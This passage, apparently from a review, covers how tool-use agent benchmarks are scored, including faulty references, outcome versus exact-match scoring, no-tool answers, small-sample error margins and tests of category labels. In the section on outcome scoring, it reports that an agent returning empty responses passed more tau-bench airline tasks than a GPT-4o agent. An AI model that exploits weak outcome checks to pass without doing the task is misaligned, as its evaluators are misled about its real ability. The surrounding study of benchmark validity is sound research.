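Vaghasiya and colleagues propose correcting the faulty references and reporting three separate results: whether the calls were right, whether the agent completed the task, and whether a check of the outcome confirms that it did. They also built a benchmark, Tool-Veritas, in which a program checks facts such as whether a file exists. A language model judges only things like the quality of the reply, and can't overrule a failed check. The agent may correct a failed call, but the benchmark records this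 separately from success on the first attempt.

Tool-Veritas agreed with the experts on 401 of 420 runs, or 95.5%. That is better than the audited benchmarks, but the researchers were testing their own design on different tasks. In all 19 errors, Tool-Veritas failed a run that the experts had passed. It wrongly failed six of GPT-4o-mini's 70 runs but none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's, so even a fairly accurate scorer can distort a comparison between models.

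### Other evidence of faulty references

Other reviewers have found similar faults. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a Princeton University project that evaluates agents, reports known problems in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original tau-bench. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes the remaining 26 tasks and the faults in the others. Some reference answers had the wrong passenger details. Others broke the airline's rules, for example by cancelling a flight that agents were not allowed to cancel. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the maintainers corrected task sets in a March 2026 release.

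New tasks can have faults even after automatic checks. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests customer service agents with emotional users, automatically replayed every reference solution to confirm that it worked. Human reviewers then checked all 580 test tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. A replay can show that the reference calls run and produce the recorded result, but not that the result is what the user asked for.

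These reviews checked for wrong answers and unclear instructions. They did not check whether tasks labelled serial or parallel had that structure, so the error rate for category labels is unknown.

### Exact matching and outcome scoring

A benchmark can compare an agent's calls with the reference or check whether the agent achieved the right result. For the traveller's question about Lisbon, exact matching accepts only the solution in the first row of the table, while outcome scoring accepts all four.

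Exact matching takes little compute, is repeatable, and shows which call or argument was wrong, as in BFCL's basic tasks. It also suits category scores, because an agent that passes a serial task this way has at least made the serial calls the task is meant to test. However, it counts sensible alternatives as failures. A mistake in the reference solution is even worse, because the program then rejects the right answer and accepts the wrong one.

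Outcome scoring avoids much of this, but an agent can reach the right outcome without doing the work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses. It passed 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of those tasks ask for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, so the right outcome is an unchanged database.

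Zhu and colleagues distinguish two conditions for a sound benchmark. Outcome validity means that a positive score indicates success at the task. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, seven had flaws in outcome validity and seven in task validity.

A category label depends on task validity. If an agent answers the question about Lisbon from memory, outcome scoring correctly records a success, but the benchmark adds it to the serial score even though the agent made no calls. Accepting other routes to the answer makes the overall score fairer but can make the category scores less meaningful.

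A task may also have more than one right outcome. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark list every state a successful agent could reach, but this is difficult when the rules are vague. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around retail policies that permit several valid interpretations. If a shop accepts returns of "unused" shoes, for example, and a customer has worn a pair once indoors, one careful agent might approve the refund and another refuse it.

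Many tasks, such as weather lookups, also leave the database unchanged, so the benchmark has to check the agent's reply. A crude search for a number in the reply can go wrong, as it did with "1628". *τ²-Bench* (2025) therefore separately checks the state of the database, the information the agent gave the user, other statements about the conversation, and the actions the agent had to take.

One compromise is to require an exact match only for calls that change state. *SABER* (2025) analyzed runs of three models on tau-bench and found that departures from the expected number of state-changing calls were the decisive predictor of failure. Each extra departure reduced the odds of success by 55% to 92% on airline tasks and by 87% to 96% on retail tasks. This supports being lenient about lookups, but the result partly follows from how tau-bench defines success. It uses the final state of the database,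 which only state-changing calls can alter.

Another compromise would be to judge each run's success by its outcome and then sort the successful runs by the calls the agent made. For a serial category, evaluators could then report how many tasks the agent solved and how many of those it solved with dependent calls.

### Answers without tools

The fourth solution in the Lisbon example, answering from memory, is common on easy tasks. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (May 2026) gave six open models 2,700 test tasks without any tools. The tasks covered calculation, factual knowledge and procedures such as tracing a computer program, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might ask for the capital of France, while a hard one might ask about an invented place that appears only in the benchmark's own documents. The table gives the share of correct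 answers for three of the models and the average for all six.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 25.2% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 48.9% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 69.1% | 21.3% |
| Average of six models | 69.4% | 54.4% | 15.5% |

These figures show that whether a task needs a call depends on the model as well as the task. For a typical easy task, Qwen3-32B usually needs no call and Qwen3-1.7B usually needs one. A "single-call" label can therefore be right for one model and wrong for another, and it can become wrong as models improve. A request for today's weather doesn't have this problem, because training can't supply the answer. The figures don't indicate how many tasks in other benchmarks need no tool, because Sun and colleagues deliberately made the easy tasks solvable without one.

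Either scoring method can misjudge a model that answers correctly without calling a tool. BFCL's simple category fails the model for making no call. Outcome scoring passes it, so its success looks like evidence of tool use. A developer may still want the call, since a remembered fact can be out of date. A model with older training data might say Bulgaria's currency is the lev, although the country adopted the euro in 2026. If the developer wants the call, the benchmark should tell the agent to use the tool, so that a model that skips it has disobeyed an instruction.

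The study also contains a label that doesn't fit this scheme. Sun and colleagues classify looking up a fact in a set of documents as "single-hop", but the agent has to make two serial calls, one to search for the right document and another to open it by its ID.

Chains can be unnecessary too. Sun and colleagues included 450 test tasks that each call for three dependent steps. With no special instructions, Qwen3-4B made 1,719 calls on these tasks and got 82.1% right. When the instructions described tools as expensive, it made only 83 calls and got 83.6% right. At most 83 of its correct answers could have involved a call, so it solved at least 293 of the 450 tasks without tools. The three-call chain is therefore one possible way to solve most of these tasks, but this model didn't need it.

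An older benchmark has the same weakness in tasks designed as chains from the start. *ToolHop* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) splits 995 questions into sequences of three to seven smaller questions, with a tool built for each. For example, to find the day of the week on which the English inventor of a certain oil engine was born, the agent is supposed to look up the inventor, then the date of birth, then the weekday. Without tools, 14 models from 2024 and earlier answered an average of 19.8% of the questions correctly. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 36.1% without tools and 38.1% when it had to use them. It may not have solved the same questions both times, but its score with tools is weak evidence of whether it can follow a chain of calls. GPT-4o gained much more from the tools, going from 23.1% to 49.0%.

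### How much a category of 20 tasks can show

A category score is uncertain even if every label and reference is right, because 20 tasks are a small sample of the tasks the category could contain. For a success rate p measured on n independent attempts, the usual 95% margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time on 20 tasks with four runs each, as in most of MCPAgentBench's categories. The effective sample size is 20 if the four runs of a task always give the same result, because the repeats then add no information, and 80 if all the runs are independent.

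| How the four runs relate | Independent attempts | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree | 20 | about ±21 points |
| Correlation of 0.5 between runs | 32 | about ±17 points |
| They are independent | 80 | about ±11 points |

The middle row divides the 80 runs by 1 + 3 × 0.5, where 3 is the number of repeats after the first run. Real agents usually fall between the extremes. Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* measures how much an agent's outcomes agree across repeated runs, and five of the listed agents score between 0.58 and 0.77.

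The margin of error for the difference between two such categories is √2 times as large, or about 15 to 30 points, so a 10-point gap between one model's serial and parallel scores could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin for a single category to 5 points would take about 370 independent tasks.

The formula is only approximate for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that it usually makes error bars too narrow when a benchmark has fewer than a few hundred tasks. For 12 successes in 20 tasks, the exact binomial method gives a range of 36% to 81%, slightly wider than the formula's 39% to 81%.

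Repeating runs reduces chance variation but does not correct for a faulty reference solution. In a category of 20 tasks, one reference that causes every correct answer to be marked wrong lowers a capable agent's score by up to five percentage points.

### Tests for a category label

The four tests below are inferences from this evidence and not an established procedure, although some benchmarks have used versions of them.

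A designer can withhold the first call's output and see whether the agent still makes the right second call. If it does so more often than guessing would allow, it doesn't need the output. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) demonstrates this with simple programs instead of language models. In its tasks, each operation requires a choice that depends on the current value of a stored number. The operations had to happen in a certain order, but when the stored numbers changed in predictable ways, one program solved every task in a set of 16-operation workflows by working out all its choices before the first call, without needing to read any results.

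Anand and colleagues then replaced the stored numbers at random after every operation and hid the new values. In tasks with eight operations and four options for each, the agent could see the value it needed only for its first choice and had to guess the other seven. Even a perfect agent would succeed only once in 16,384 (4⁷) attempts on average. When the values were visible, a program that kept track of them succeeded every time. Withholding a result should cause a similarly large drop in success in any task with a real data dependency, unless the missing value is easy to guess.

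The collapse would not show that the task needs two calls, because an agent with the right tool might still solve it in one. The designer should therefore also search for alternative solutions. One inexpensive way is to run several strong models with the full list of tools, tell them to make as few calls as possible, and read the successful runs. A useful rule from *When Agents Look the Same* is to count a tool as mandatory for a task only if every successful model used it. A success without the tool proves that the task doesn't need it. If every successful model used the tool, that is weaker evidence that the task does need it, since the models may all tend to call it unnecessarily.

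*From Evidence to Action* (2026), a benchmark about gathering evidence before acting, checked its own tasks for alternative solutions by altering recorded runs so that the agent obtained the necessary facts in other valid ways, and then scoring the runs again. The scoring program wrongly rejected four of the altered runs. Two retrieved the information by a different path, one found the same fact with a different tool, and one pieced the evidence together from several results. The paper reports correcting the program before the final evaluation and repeating the check, including on runs that the program was supposed to reject.

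Two people could also label each task independently, seeing the request and the tools but not the reference solution. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *AgentProcessBench* for the quality of individual steps. Two experts marked each of 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. The steps came from 1,000 runs on BFCL, tau²-bench and two question-answering benchmarks. The experts agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767 (1 is perfect agreement).

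People may agree less about structure, as two developers did when they judged possible links between tools for Lee and colleagues. Fan and colleagues' experts could also consult official solutions and labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. Disagreements about category labels would be useful, because a task that one person calls serial and another calls parallel probably has more than one good solution.

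A designer can test whether a category measures the effect of structure by comparing matched tasks. In one version, a traveller asks for a list of hotels in Paris and a booking at the Hotel Lumière. In the other, the traveller also gives the hotel's ID. Both versions need the same two calls with the same arguments, but only the first has a data dependency. If agents do equally well on both, the dependency doesn't make the task harder.

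*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) comes close to this design for teams of agents. It gives each team 20 small programming jobs and varies how many form a chain, from two in the most parallel version to ten in the mixed version and 16 in the most serial. Each job is to write one function, so the amount of work is similar across versions, although the functions may differ.

Longer tasks are harder to match. Anand and colleagues kept the number of operations at eight and varied only the dependencies. One design has separate chains of equal length, and the other has layers in which every operation must wait for the whole previous layer. The table shows how many orders of the eight operations are valid.

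| Depth | Separate chains | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,320 | 40,320 |
| 2 | 2,520 | 576 |
| 4 | 70 | 16 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Greater depth leaves the agent with fewer valid orders, so a designer can't change depth alone. At a depth of two, with the same number of operations, a program that picks an order at random succeeds once in 16 attempts with chains and once in 70 with layers. Anand and colleagues tried the tasks on GPT-6 Luna, but with too few runs to show how structure affects a current model. In one comparison it solved two of three tasks at a depth of one and all three at a depth of eight, but in a later set of 16 tasks it did worse on the deeper ones. A larger study could test both chains and layers at each depth to see whether structure has an effect that depth doesn't capture.
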